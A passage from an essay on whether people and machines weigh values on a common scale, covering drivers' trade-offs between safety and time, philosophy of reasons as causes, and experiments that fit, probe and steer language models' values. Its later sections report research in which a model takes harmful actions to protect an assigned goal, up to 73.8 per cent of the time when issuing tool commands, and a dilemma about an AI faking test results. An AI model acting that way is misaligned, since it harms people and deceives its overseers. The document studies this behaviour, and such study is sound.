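The compromise effect is much harder for them to explain. The motorway in the middle is neither the safest route nor the fastest, so a driver who chooses by one covering value should never take it, whichever value the mountain road brings to mind. Adding up ranks does not explain the choice either, because all three routes score 4. They could say that avoiding extremes is a covering value, but they would need evidence for this beyond the choices it is supposed to explain.

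Sripada's answer, that attention shifts between attributes, explains the similarity effect but doesn't by itself explain the attraction effect, in which adding a route that resembles the town road leads more drivers to choose the town road. Decision field theory can explain both, because similar options in the model also inhibit one another, and a clearly worse option ends up strengthening the one it resembles. A common scale can therefore accommodate all three effects if the model includes enough mechanisms. The effects then don't refute the scale, but they lend it little support, since they did not lead anyone to expect one in the first place.

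Walasek and Brown predict that the effects will vanish once an experimenter says which value should matter. That result would not settle the dispute either, because the common-scale view predicts it too. A person who gives all the weight to battery life has no other value to trade off against it. Walasek and Brown also suspect that much of the effects comes from laboratory tasks that leave people guessing what the choice is about, and that in everyday life it is usually clear which goal matters, though it is not clear to the driver at 8.43.

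The recordings seem to show that a brain can put unlike goods on a scale built for the occasion, and that exchange rates can stay steady while the neurons behind them change. This makes it unlikely that brains have only rankings or fixed rules, at least in monkeys comparing a few familiar juices, or that they have one permanent scale with the same neurons and units for everything. How far this extends is uncertain. Juice arrives within seconds and a monkey can taste thousands of drops, whereas the driver has never experienced a fatal crash, and none of these experiments involved giving up safety to save time.

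## How drivers trade safety against time

Drivers give up safety to save time every day, so their behaviour should show whether they have a stable exchange rate between the two. But we can work out a driver's exchange rate from her speed only if we know how many minutes she thought she would save, how dangerous she thought that speed was, and whether she was worried about anything else, such as a fine.

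### A model of speed choice

*Trade-Off Decisions in Selecting Driving Speeds*, an appendix to the US report *Managing Speed* from the National Academies Press, describes economists' standard model of this choice. Each way of making a trip has a travel time and a risk of death or injury. The model first discards any option that is both slower and riskier than another. This removes the side street from the earlier example, because the town road is both faster and safer, but keeps all three of the driver's speeds. The remaining options form the "Pareto frontier", where she can save time only by accepting more risk. Roads and cars determine this frontier, whatever she values.

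Her values determine which point on the frontier she chooses. At the earlier rate of 3 minutes per 1 in 10 million, she drives at 60 km/h. However, the model assumes that a traveller wants a larger reduction in risk in return for an extra hour on a short trip than on a long one, so the same driver can trade at different rates on different trips without being inconsistent.

The formal model leaves out fines, but according to the appendix, many drivers may mostly be trading time against the chance and size of a penalty. Ignoring fines can therefore distort what we infer about drivers' values from their speeds. At the assumed prices, and counting the passenger's time, the faster trip was worth 3.33 dollars and its extra risk cost 2.60 dollars. Suppose the legal limit is 60 km/h and driving at 80 carries a 1 in 100 chance of a 100-dollar fine. The fine costs the driver another dollar on average,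 so the slower trip becomes the better choice. If she takes it, an observer who ignores the fine will overestimate how much she values safety.

Fines can't fully explain why drivers limit their speed. Even where police rarely enforce the limit, almost nobody drives as fast as the car can go, and drivers slow down in bad weather, often to well below the limit. This is good evidence that safety affects their speed, but it doesn't show that they weigh safety against time. A driver who simply keeps her risk below 2 in 10 million will also slow down when rain makes the road more dangerous.

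Some motorists say they are not conscious of any trade-off. The appendix suggests that they have learned from experience which speeds are a reasonable compromise on which roads, and that they follow these rules of thumb except in unfamiliar conditions, when they think about the trade-off. Sripada explains shortcuts in much the same way. But some drivers, according to the appendix, may base their rule of thumb on the posted limit. If a driver always goes 5 km/h over the limit, her speed depends largely on how the highway department traded safety against time.

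### Three exchange rates that should agree

Hess, Orr and Sheldon (2012), in *Consistency and fungibility of monetary valuations in transport*, applied the stricter test of a common scale described earlier, in which any two of the exchange rates among money, time and safety must determine the third. They asked the same 397 people about all three. These people were rail passengers, not drivers, and had recently travelled for about an hour to or from London.

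In an online survey, each person made five choices between a faster journey and a cheaper one, five between a safer and a cheaper one, and five between a safer and a faster one, with the three sets in random order. Times and fares were up to 20 per cent above or below those of the person's own recent trip. Because people struggle with very small probabilities, the survey described safety as the number of minor injuries a year on all rail journeys to and from London, which ranged from 3,200 to 4,800.

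Hess and colleagues assumed that people usually take the option with the higher total value, with some random error, and looked for the weights that made the actual choices most likely. The table gives the resulting exchange rates at a fare of 15 pounds, the average in the sample.

| | Estimated directly | Inferred from the other two | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of one minute | 11.07 pence | 7.81 pence | −29% |
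| Minutes given up for 1,000 fewer injuries | 42.75 | 30.15 | −29% |
| Money given up for 1,000 fewer injuries | 3.34 pounds | 4.73 pounds | +42% |

People who value time at 11.07 pence a minute and would pay 3.34 pounds to prevent 1,000 injuries should be willing to give up about 30 minutes to prevent them, but their direct choices between time and safety implied nearly 43 minutes. The inferred monetary values of time and safety both fall outside the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the direct estimates, and the inferred rate between safety and time falls just inside.

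A traveller with exactly these rates could end up worse off by her own choices. She accepts a journey 42 minutes longer to prevent 1,000 injuries. Then she accepts 1,000 more injuries for a ticket that costs 3.35 pounds less, and spends the 3.35 pounds on a train that is 31 minutes faster. After these three choices, the fare and the number of injuries are the same as at the start, but her journey takes 11 minutes longer.

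Hess and colleagues suspect, but aren't certain, that the cause is "mental accounting", the economist Richard Thaler's term for people's habit of treating money differently depending on what it is for. People often spend money to save time or to be safer, for example on smoke alarms or bicycle helmets, so a price may remind them of what else they could do with the money. They rarely trade safety directly against time, and when they do, safety may seem far more important. Hess and colleagues also compare the result to preference reversals, although here nobody had to name a price.

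Another possible explanation is that each person does use a common scale, but people value time differently. For example, two travellers might each pay 3 pounds to prevent 1,000 injuries, while one values a minute at 5 pence and the other at 15. The first should then give up 60 minutes to prevent the injuries and the second 20, an average of 40. But their average value of a minute is 10 pence, which would imply 30 minutes. Each traveller is consistent, yet the averages disagree in the same direction as in the survey. Hess and colleagues' estimates are not simple averages, but their model did not allow for differences between people, which they list as a subject for further work.

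The inconsistency is also moderate. A model with a single set of rates for all 5,955 choices gave 10.50 pence a minute, 35.10 minutes and 3.68 pounds, and fitted the choices only slightly worse than three separate models did. An error of this size can still change a decision. At the assumed prices, the driver should give up 3.9 minutes to avoid a risk of 1 in 10 million. If her direct answer were higher by the same proportion as in the survey, it would be about 5.5 minutes. A faster trip that saved ten minutes but added 2 in 10 million to the risk would be worth taking at the first rate, which requires a saving of at least 7.8 minutes, but not at the second, which requires 11.

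### What higher speed limits reveal

Survey respondents consider imaginary trips, but American legislators faced a real trade-off in 1987, when Congress allowed states to raise the speed limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 miles per hour (from 89 to 105 km/h). Forty states did so immediately. In *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2004) used the states' decisions to estimate how much saved travel time they had accepted in exchange for each life lost.

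They had complete data for 21 of these states and compared the affected roads with similar roads where the limit stayed at 55. Average speed rose by about 2.5 miles per hour, and the fatality rate by roughly 35 per cent. In The Daily Princetonian's *Professors calculate monetary statistical value of human life* (2002), Ashenfelter gave the totals as 45 million hours saved and 360 lives lost, or 125,000 hours per life. Ashenfelter and Greenstone valued those 125,000 hours at 1.54 million dollars in 1997 prices, based on the average wage.

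This figure is an upper bound on the value of a statistical life to the states that accepted the trade, because a state that valued a life at 1 million dollars, or at half a million, would also have raised the speed limit. For comparison with the driver, 125,000 hours per death is 45 seconds of a car's travel time for each 1 in 10 million chance of a death. With 1.7 people in the average car, that is about 1.3 minutes of people's time. The official American prices for 2024 put the figure at 3.8 minutes, so the states accepted roughly three times as much risk for each minute saved as those prices imply.

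In a companion paper, *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone say that inferring what drivers valued from what legislators accepted requires two assumptions. Legislators must have known what a higher speed limit would do, and their decision must have reflected the wishes of a driver and voter with preferences near the middle. They find both assumptions plausible, because a widely distributed report had set out the effects in 1984 and none of the states later reversed its decision.

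Estimates for single states range from −1.12 million dollars in Arkansas to 9.71 million in Wisconsin, but this is poor evidence that the states had different exchange rates. The most extreme estimates are the least precise, and a statistical test could not rule out that the underlying relation between time and deaths was the same in all 21 states. The companion paper also shows how journals could exaggerate the value of a life by publishing only statistically significant results. The average is 1.14 million dollars over all 21 states, but 2.31 million over the three with significant results.

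Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, studied the speed limit increases of 1987 and 1996 in California, Oregon and Washington, and separated a driver's own costs from those she imposes on others. When the limit rose by 10 miles per hour, drivers went 3 to 4 miles per hour faster and fatal accidents increased by 34 to 60 per cent. Air pollution near the roads also rose, as did late fetal deaths among women who lived nearby.

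Van Benthem then calculated the value of a statistical life at which costs and benefits would balance. It was $5.08 million, in 2006 dollars, when he counted only fatal accidents. Adding injuries, property damage, fuel, climate damage and the health of infants and fetuses lowered it to $1.96 million, and adding the less certain effects of pollution on adults' health lowered it to $0.87 million. Since governments use much higher values than these, he concludes that the states should not have raised the limit. He puts the best limit a little below 55 miles per hour, because driving more slowly than that saves little fuel and avoids little pollution.

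For a driver who counts only her own costs, speeding up breaks even if she values her life at 6.02 million dollars. This is close to the value that the US Environmental Protection Agency uses, so van Benthem concludes that many drivers were rational to speed up. His conclusion depends heavily on the value of time. He valued an hour at the average after-tax wage, but under the Department of Transportation's guidelines the break-even value fell to 2.36 million dollars. The break-even value is also calculated for an average driver and does not measure how much any driver actually valued her life.

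Legislators may have cared about their voters' wish to drive faster and ignored the harm to everyone else. They may also have been unaware of some of the harm, as van Benthem points out, because official documents hardly mentioned non-fatal accidents or pollution, and most of the evidence on pollution and health did not exist in 1987. In that case, their decision does not show that they would knowingly have accepted this harm in exchange for faster driving.

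Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, in *The consumer-citizen duality*, discuss ten reasons why people prefer safety as citizens and speed as drivers. The same person can have both preferences with a single exchange rate between time and risk. Suppose driving at 80 km/h instead of 60 saves a driver five minutes, and adds a risk of 1 in 10 million for her and the same for people in other cars. If she treats a risk of 1 in 10 million as equivalent to losing three minutes, she gains by driving at 80. But if everybody drives at 80, she also bears the risk that others impose on her, and her total extra risk is equivalent to losing six minutes, which is more than the five she saves. She would therefore vote for a limit of 60 km/h but break it whenever she could.

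Before Ashenfelter and Greenstone isolated the effect of the new speed limit, they found almost no correlation between speeds and deaths, although driving faster is plainly more dangerous. Their explanation is that drivers slow down on dangerous roads and in poor weather, which hides the effect of speed on deaths. This is the clearest sign in this research that drivers themselves care about risk.

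### Misjudged minutes

All these calculations use the minutes that drivers really save, but drivers may be mistaken about them. Travel time in minutes is 60 times the distance in kilometres divided by the speed in km/h, so each further increase in speed saves less time. On the driver's 20 km trip, four equal increases have very different effects:

| Increase in speed | Travel time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
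| 40 to 60 km/h | 30 to 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 60 to 80 km/h | 20 to 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 80 to 100 km/h | 15 to 12 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 100 to 120 km/h | 12 to 10 minutes | 2 minutes |

People tend to underestimate the time saved by speeding up from a low speed and overestimate the time saved by speeding up from a high speed. Stockholm University's *Mental models of driving and speed* traces the discovery of this "time-saving bias" to work by the psychologist Ola Svenson in 1970. *Misestimations by taxi and car drivers* (2012) describes a later experiment in which Svenson asked people which of two road improvements would save more time. According to SciTechDaily, most preferred raising the average speed from 70 to 110 km/h over raising it from 30 to 40. Over 100 km, the first improvement saves 31 minutes and the second saves 50.

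Driving doesn't seem to correct the time-saving bias. Eriksson, Svenson and Eriksson (2013), in *The time-saving bias*, had people drive a set distance in a simulator, then drive it again at whatever speed they thought would save exactly three minutes. The bias still affected the speeds they chose. On a 20 km trip, saving three minutes means going from 40 to about 44 km/h, or from 100 to about 133. A driver who adds the same amount to both speeds will arrive too early on the slower trip or too late on the faster one.

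The bias can make a stable exchange rate look unstable. Suppose a driver always needs to save at least 3 minutes to accept each additional 1 in 10 million of risk. On a 20 km stretch of motorway, going from 100 to 120 km/h adds that much risk and saves two minutes, but she thinks it saves four, so she speeds up. On a 10 km trip through town, going from 30 to 40 km/h adds the same risk and saves five minutes, but she thinks it saves two, so she doesn't speed up. An observer who measured the actual time savings would infer that she requires at most two minutes on the motorway and more than five in town, although she requires three in both places.

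So some drivers go faster than is best for them by their own standards. *The private (unnoticed) welfare cost of highway speeding behavior* argues that they use more fuel and run a higher risk of an accident as a result. A defender of the common scale could also use the bias to explain away any inconsistent pair of speeds, by attributing it to mistaken beliefs about time. An investigator can rule this out by asking drivers, before they set off, how many minutes they expect to save, and using those figures instead of the actual savings.

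### What drivers do at junctions

Even a driver who judged every minute correctly might trade safety for time at a different rate on each trip. NZ Transport Agency's *Car passenger valuations of quantity and quality of time savings* (2014) reports exploratory interviews in ten New Zealand households about paying to save time. People's answers often depended on how long the trip was, how often they made it and how rushed they were. Having young children in the car could make saving time considerably more valuable, especially on longer trips. What drivers and passengers would pay separately did not simply add up to what they would pay together, so doubling the driver's five minutes to include her passenger may overstate what the time is worth to them. Ten households are too few to measure these effects, and the interviews did not cover safety.

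In *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023) used drone recordings of real traffic to study how drivers weigh safety against progress. They analysed 1,667 encounters at a busy intersection, 2,441 at a roundabout and 288 at a pedestrian crossing. In each encounter, a driver could proceed or wait, and each action had separate scores for safety and progress, both between −1 and 1. They compared how well drivers' choices could be explained by weighting the two scores or by setting a limit on safety.

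In one of their examples, a driver wants to turn right while an oncoming car speeds up. Waiting scores 0.5 for safety and 0.1 for progress, and turning scores −0.9 and 1. If $w$ is the weight on safety and $1-w$ the weight on progress, waiting is at least as good when

$$0.5w + 0.1(1-w) \ \geq\ -0.9w + 1(1-w),$$

which means that $w$ is at least about 0.39. A driver who waits could therefore have any weight from 0.39 to 1.

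Some weighting of safety against progress fitted every choice in all three places. This shows little, because when one of two actions is safer and the other gets the driver further, some weighting will justify either. A safety limit explained 68 to 72 per cent of choices at the intersection, and between 57 and 100 per cent at the other two places, depending on whether the model assumed that drivers anticipate what others will do. The formula for this limit scores an action on progress if it is safe enough and on safety if it isn't, and the action with the highest score is chosen. An unsafe action can therefore be chosen over a safe one that makes very little progress, which a real limit would forbid.

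Most of the estimated weights were close to 0 or 1, and Sarkar and colleagues take this to mean that drivers mostly attend to either safety or progress instead of mixing them. Walasek and Brown would expect this of people who choose by one covering value at a time. But the method may have produced much of the pattern. Where several weights fit a choice, it selects the one that gives the chosen action the highest total. In the example, the total for waiting is $0.1 + 0.4w$, which is highest when $w$ is 1, and the total for turning is $1 - 1.9w$, which is highest when $w$ is 0. A driver whose real weight was 0.5 would wait, and the method would estimate her weight as 1, as if she cared only about safety.

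Sarkar and colleagues assessed the stability of the weights and limits by comparing drivers travelling at different speeds. The weights differed significantly in 72 per cent of comparisons, but the limits in only 42 per cent. Where there was a difference, faster drivers had lower weights on safety and lower limits. People who care less about safety may drive faster, or drivers may care less about stopping once they are moving quickly. The recordings can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

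Sarkar and colleagues also predicted choices that they had not used for the estimates. Letting the weight or limit depend on the driver's speed, the manoeuvre and the type of junction gave better predictions than weighting safety and progress equally everywhere. Weights predicted better at the intersection and the roundabout, and limits at the pedestrian crossing, where drivers are more cautious. A rule of always waiting for others did worse. These results don't rule out a constant exchange rate, because equal weights may have been the wrong constant. A fairer comparison would have used the single weight that best fitted all the choices. The three places also come from separate sets of recordings, so a difference between the roundabout and the crossing may be a difference between drivers. Only recordings of the same driver in both places would show whether she weighs minutes against risk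 on the open road but refuses to take any chances near pedestrians.

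## Whether a represented value causes the choice

Recordings of one driver at both the roundabout and the crossing would still yield only a weight that fits her choices, and that weight may summarise them without having caused any of them. Donald Davidson described this problem in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not do it for that reason. If the driver who is low on fuel stays at 60 km/h only to save fuel, she values her passenger's safety and drives slowly, but she does not drive slowly because she values that safety.

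Davidson answered that a reason explains an action only if it causes the action. He later saw that this is not quite enough. In "Freedom to Act" (1973), he imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope and wants to be rid of the weight. The thought that he could let go unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire causes the other man's fall, but he does not let go for that reason. The driver's fear of hurting her passenger could likewise make her leg shake until her foot slips off the pedal. Her concern for safety would then slow the car, but she would not have chosen a speed. Davidson despaired of spelling out which causal routes are the right ones, and the same difficulty arises in experiments on machines.

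### Telling a cause from a summary

We can test whether a represented value causes a choice by changing the representation, holding everything else fixed, and seeing whether the choice changes. A close correlation between the two isn't enough. A speedometer needle follows a car's speed almost perfectly, but pushing the needle back to 60 doesn't slow the car the way easing off the accelerator does.

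Suppose the driver really has a weight of 0.6 on safety and 0.4 on time, and someone could set both to 0.5. The 60 km/h trip would then score 0.70 and the 80 km/h trip 0.725, so she should speed up. Her exchange rate would fall from 3 minutes to 2 minutes per 1 in 10 million of added risk, so she should also start accepting trades she used to refuse, such as an added risk of 3 in 10 million to save 7.5 minutes. If the weights only summarise her choices, she has no internal weights that someone could change.

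A negative result is harder to interpret. If the worried driver's concern for her passenger is removed, she may still drive at 60 because her fuel is low. Her concern may nevertheless have caused her to drive at that speed before it was removed, with the low fuel as a backup reason. To test this, the experimenter would also have to fill the tank, so that neither reason remained.

### Explanations that cite preferences

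People explain their choices by citing what they wanted, what they believed, and which options they preferred to others. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, builds software agents that explain themselves in the same terms, and calls the preferences "valuings". A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent has a tree of goals, with one or more ways to reach each, and checks its beliefs to see which ways are available.

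In the main example, the agent wants coffee. Kitchen coffee is free but poor and requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a colleague's. A colleague called Ann has decent free coffee in her office, if she is there. The shop sells good coffee, but it is expensive. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee. Asked why it fetched its own card, it gives six factors:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
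- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Ann's absence made office coffee unavailable, so the agent never rejected it. The agent could have gone to the shop, but preferred not to. If someone asks why it fetched its own card *instead of a colleague's*, the answer need only include that it had its own card and preferred that one, because the other factors would have been the same either way. Similarly, explaining why the driver chose 60 instead of 80 requires mentioning her values, but explaining why she chose this road instead of the motorway may require mentioning only the roadworks.

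Winikoff's basic procedure infers the agent's preferences from its choice, so the explanation lists any option that was open but not taken as less valued. An agent that chose between the kitchen and the shop by rolling a die would give the same six factors. "It preferred kitchen coffee" would then be as empty as "she values five minutes more than the risk". Winikoff notes that designers can make the explanation more precise by adding each option's effects on the agent's values. The explanation can then be tested by changing those effects. If the agent avoids the shop because of the price, making shop coffee free should change where it goes.

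Winikoff also tested the explanations on people and analysed answers from 104 of them. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones (the "instead of" kind), and a third received none. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the machine had acted correctly than people who had received no explanation. People preferred the contrastive version in two scenarios and the full version in two others.

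The same software generated both kinds of explanation for the same decisions, so the difference in trust cannot come from one kind being true and the other false. How convincing people find an explanation is therefore poor evidence that it is correct about what caused the decision.

### Defending choices one did not make

People can also convince themselves that they had reasons for a choice they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On a few trials, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. In the other cases, they explained why they had chosen a face they had turned down, and some cited details that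 only that face had. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had picked wore none. These explanations were about as specific and confident as those people gave for their real choices.

Johansson and Hall called this choice blindness. In 2012, Hall and colleagues found it in moral opinions too. They used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each person's answers, and about two thirds of 160 people accepted at least one of the reversals as their own view. Many then argued for the reversed view.

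These experiments show that people can fluently explain a choice by citing something they value, even when that value cannot have caused the choice because they never made it. Their original choices may still have had reasons. Somebody may have picked a face for its smile and then lost track of which face that was. If the driver says she stayed at 60 for her passenger's sake, her confidence adds little evidence that this was the reason. It would help more to know how fast she drives with no passenger and a nearly empty tank.

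### Scales fitted to a language model's answers

Researchers can come close to resetting the weight a language model gives to a single value, which nobody can do in a driver. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can read these numbers and can change the model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to them, which is called *steering*.

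Much of the research examines only models' answers, without testing whether a represented value causes them. In *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between pairs of hypothetical outcomes and fitted a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, to their choices. Larger models had more coherent preferences. But these numbers can fit a model's choices even if the model doesn't compute them, as is also true for people.

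A harder test is whether the fitted numbers predict choices of a different kind. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, ran one on a single open model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They wrote 14 goals and 18 harms, and first made the model compare goals only with goals and harms only with harms. From these comparisons they fitted two scales, on which the probability of judging item $i$ the weightier of two depends on the difference between their numbers:

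$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

A lead of 2 units, for example, gives a probability of 88 per cent. The fitted order agreed with the model's answers for 99 per cent of the pairs of goals and 98 per cent of the pairs of harms. Then came 252 conflicts, in each of which the model could save a goal only by doing one of the harms. Jaipersaud and Creager predicted how strongly it would lean towards harm with a simple sum:

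$$\text{lean towards harm} \approx \alpha + \beta_G \times \text{importance of the goal} - \beta_H \times \text{severity of the harm}$$

This prediction explained 56 per cent of the variation among conflicts held back from the fitting, compared with 23 per cent for importance alone and 30 per cent for severity alone. It did almost as well for a goal or a harm that appeared in none of the conflicts used for fitting. So the numbers, unlike an empty weight, predict choices that were not used to calculate them.

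When Jaipersaud and Creager instead fitted a separate number for every goal and every harm directly to the conflicts, the share rose to 81 per cent. Most of what the scales had missed could therefore still be described by adding up numbers for goals and harms. Some goals counted for more or less against harms than their rank among goals had suggested. Similarly, a driver might rank punctuality near the top of her goals but give it up more readily than most of the others when it conflicts with safety.

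### Stated priorities and chosen ones

Other researchers ask a model which values it puts first and compare the answers with its choices. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with 16 values and 3,000 dilemmas in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* In one dilemma, an AI system discovers that another has faked some of its test results, but exposing this would halt trials that are helping terminal patients. Each time a model chose an action, the researchers counted a win for the values behind it over the values behind the alternative, and they used these wins to rank the values.

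In both models whose stated values were examined, the ranking of values based on the model's statements had a slightly negative correlation with the ranking based on its choices (−0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Both models ranked privacy 14th in their statements and first in their choices. The choices were also more consistent across settings than the statements were across wordings.

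The choices don't establish what the models really value, because another language model decided which values lay behind each action, and an action could have several. A refusal to hand over patients' records counts as a win for privacy even if the model refused because of a rule about obeying the law. This is Davidson's problem again, because privacy can support an action without being the reason the model performed it.

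Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, compared ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, tradition and power. Each model filled in a 40-item questionnaire and then answered 1,440 questions about concrete conflicts. All ten models gave benevolence and tradition higher priority in the conflict questions than in the questionnaire. Nine gave power and conformity lower priority, and eight gave lower priority to universalism, meaning concern for all people and for nature.

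This shift is compatible with a stable exchange rate. How much a value counts in a dilemma depends on how much of it is at stake, which a questionnaire doesn't specify. The driver's weights likewise depended on the range of times and risks under consideration.

Instructions changed the priorities much more. Zhang and colleagues had the models answer neutrally, then in a role on each side of the conflict. For 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the value scored highest in the role that favoured it and lowest in the opposing one. When GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were told to live by a single supreme principle, they ranked it first in all 20 tests, even when it was power or hedonism, which normally came ninth or tenth. A demand for an immediate, binding choice raised the priority of security and lowered that of hedonism in every model. When a prompt invited criticism of a value, all ten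 models still declined on balance to condemn self-direction or universalism, but all turned against power.

An actor can play a miser without being one, so following a role shows that a model can represent a priority and act on it, but hardly that the priority was its own. An instruction also changes every word that follows from it, along with whatever priority it affects. (Zhang and colleagues say plainly that their account covers only behaviour. A language model also did the scoring, though its scores agreed with three human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.)

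### One conflict, six ways of asking

A model can seem to have very different priorities depending on how it has to answer, even when it isn't asked to play a role. Jaipersaud and Creager took 94 of their conflicts, wrote a short fictional situation around each, and varied only how the model had to answer and how much it had to find out for itself.

| What the model had to do | Harmful outcomes |
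|---|---|
| Pick one of two labels | 37.5% |
| Describe its next action in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Issue a command to one of five software tools | 73.8% |
| Act in a mailbox, with the conflict spelled out | 45.3% |
| Act in a mailbox, with the relevant messages open but the conflict left to infer | 25.4% |
| Act in a mailbox, and find the messages first | 2.8% |

Someone who used only the five tools would report that this model usually protects its goal even when doing so causes harm, while someone who used only the last mailbox would report that it almost never does. The figure for the last mailbox is low mainly because the model never reached a decision in 84 per cent of those runs, not because it showed restraint. About one in six of the remaining runs ended in harm. With the tool command, slightly fewer answers settled the conflict than with the free sentence, but the harmful share of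 those that did rose from 52 to 85 per cent.

Adding the fictional situation moved the model strongly towards refusal, by roughly the same amount in every conflict. The conflicts in which it had leaned furthest towards harm still tended to be the ones in which it leaned furthest that way afterwards (a rank correlation of 0.69). A measured priority may therefore help predict which conflicts are riskier, but be of very little use in predicting how often the model will do harm.

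In another experiment, the model was supposed to choose between harm and refusal with a single token and then carry out an action, but Jaipersaud and Creager inserted the token themselves, sometimes using one the model would almost never have produced. The model took the harmful action about 98 per cent of the time after an inserted choice of harm and about 3 per cent of the time after an inserted refusal. Knowing how strongly the model had leaned towards harm or refusal did little to improve predictions of its action from the inserted token.

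When the photographs were swapped, people defended a choice someone else had given them, and the model similarly carried out a choice it was given. The intervention on the model also identifies a cause. The model's leaning affects which token it writes, but once the token is written, it almost completely determines the action. This holds in a setting with two permitted actions and one step, but may not hold for a model working freely over many steps.

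### Reading priorities inside the model, and changing them

In *BACH-V*, Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026) looked for values in the activations of six open models. For each of ten values, such as curiosity, equality and rest, they trained a *probe*, a formula that estimates from the activations how relevant a passage is to the value. The training passages discussed the value in general terms, but the probes also responded to the right value in stories that illustrated it and in reasoning about decisions. Adding a probe's pattern to the activations made a model more likely to judge that an event involved the value and to choose the option that served it. Subtracting the pattern had the opposite effect.

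Steering did not change whether the models classified a general description as being about the value. *BACH-V* suggests that abstract values may serve as stable anchors. It is at least as likely that steering had little room to change these classifications because they were already nearly certain. For the events and decisions, the experimenters had removed the cases in which a model's classification was nearly certain.

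These choices involved one value at a time, whereas *Constitutional Value Potentials* (Che and Wu, 2026) studied conflicts between pairs of values. In a typical request, a user wants help knocking down a wasp nest above the front door that night. The model receives an instruction to put either safety or usefulness first, and a second language model scores from 0 to 100 how well the response preserved each value. The difference between the scores shows which value the response preserved better and by how much.

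For each pair of values, they first find the direction in the activations that best predicts which one wins. They then find an axis that these directions share. Finally, they give each value a position, or *loading*, so that the gap between two loadings matches the direction for that pair. Suppose privacy has a loading of 0.3, honesty 0.1 and helpfulness −0.4 (invented figures). The gaps between privacy and helpfulness (0.7) and between honesty and helpfulness (0.5) come from observed conflicts. The gap between privacy and honesty (0.2) follows from these, even though they used no conflicts between those two values. Ten loadings on a common scale give the gaps for all 45 pairs.

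Che and Wu tested such derived predictions on five models. They measured how often the readout ranked a response that broke the stated priority above one that kept it. The averages ranged from 69 to 81 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they used some observed conflicts for the pair, they predicted the outcome with 79 to 88 per cent success before the model had written anything. A program given only the words of the request and the instruction had 68 to 70 per cent success. So the model contains something relevant to the choice before it makes the choice, as a real explanation requires.

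They then steered Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on eight pairs without giving it any instruction about priorities. On an outcome scale from −100 to 100, steering in opposite ways along the derived direction produced results that differed by 42.8 points on average, and the outcome shifted as intended for all eight pairs. The difference was 59.0 points with directions fitted to the pair itself and 3.2 points with random directions of the same size.

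The effect for honesty against wellbeing was small, however, and some single random directions produced large changes. Stronger steering also made the responses less coherent. As with Davidson's climber, this complicates the causal claim, because a model that writes muddled text may fail to help with the wasp nest without having given safety any priority. When Che and Wu used ten pairs to predict unobserved relations, the method put honesty and fairness on the wrong side of privacy. Only one observed pair connected privacy to the other values, so privacy's predicted position was little better than a guess.

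The most awkward result for a set of separate weights is that directions worked on the wrong pairs. When Che and Wu steered one conflict with the direction from another, the outcome moved by more than 10 points in 86 per cent of 90 combinations. If a push towards harmlessness over helpfulness also favours privacy over autonomy, it has not just raised the weight of harmlessness. Che and Wu observe that the shared axis mostly contrasts helpfulness and autonomy with everything else, and separates the protective values from one another much less well. It may be closer to a dial between doing what the user asks and holding back than to a scale of worth. (It is not merely a tendency to refuse, since most of the predictive power survived when they removed the direction associated with refusals.)

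### Changing a state while the words stay the same

Steering usually changes what a model writes, and because that text becomes part of the model's input, a later choice may depend on the text alone. Berg and Kaiser (2026) avoided this problem in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, where valence means the goodness or badness of a state. They computed the difference between a model's average activations on short first-person passages about pleasant states, such as contentment and relief, and unpleasant ones, such as dread and frustration. They then removed some patterns common to neutral text and added the result to the model's activations.

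Without steering, the model "visits" two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and describes what it experiences there. Berg and Kaiser then run the finished text through the model again, adding the pleasant or unpleasant pattern only while it processes the visits to one of the zones. A language model stores intermediate results for the text it has read and uses them later, so the steering leaves a trace in those results. They then switch the steering off and ask the model in which zone it would like to continue. The visible text is the same in all conditions.

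In OLMo-2-32B, the more pleasant the pattern, the more strongly the model favoured the steered zone, while unpleasant patterns made it less likely to choose that zone. Random patterns of the same strength had much smaller effects, as did patterns for indoor versus outdoor, large versus small and fast versus slow. The effect reversed when the model was asked which zone to avoid, which rules out the possibility that steering just makes the model more likely to write the steered zone's name.

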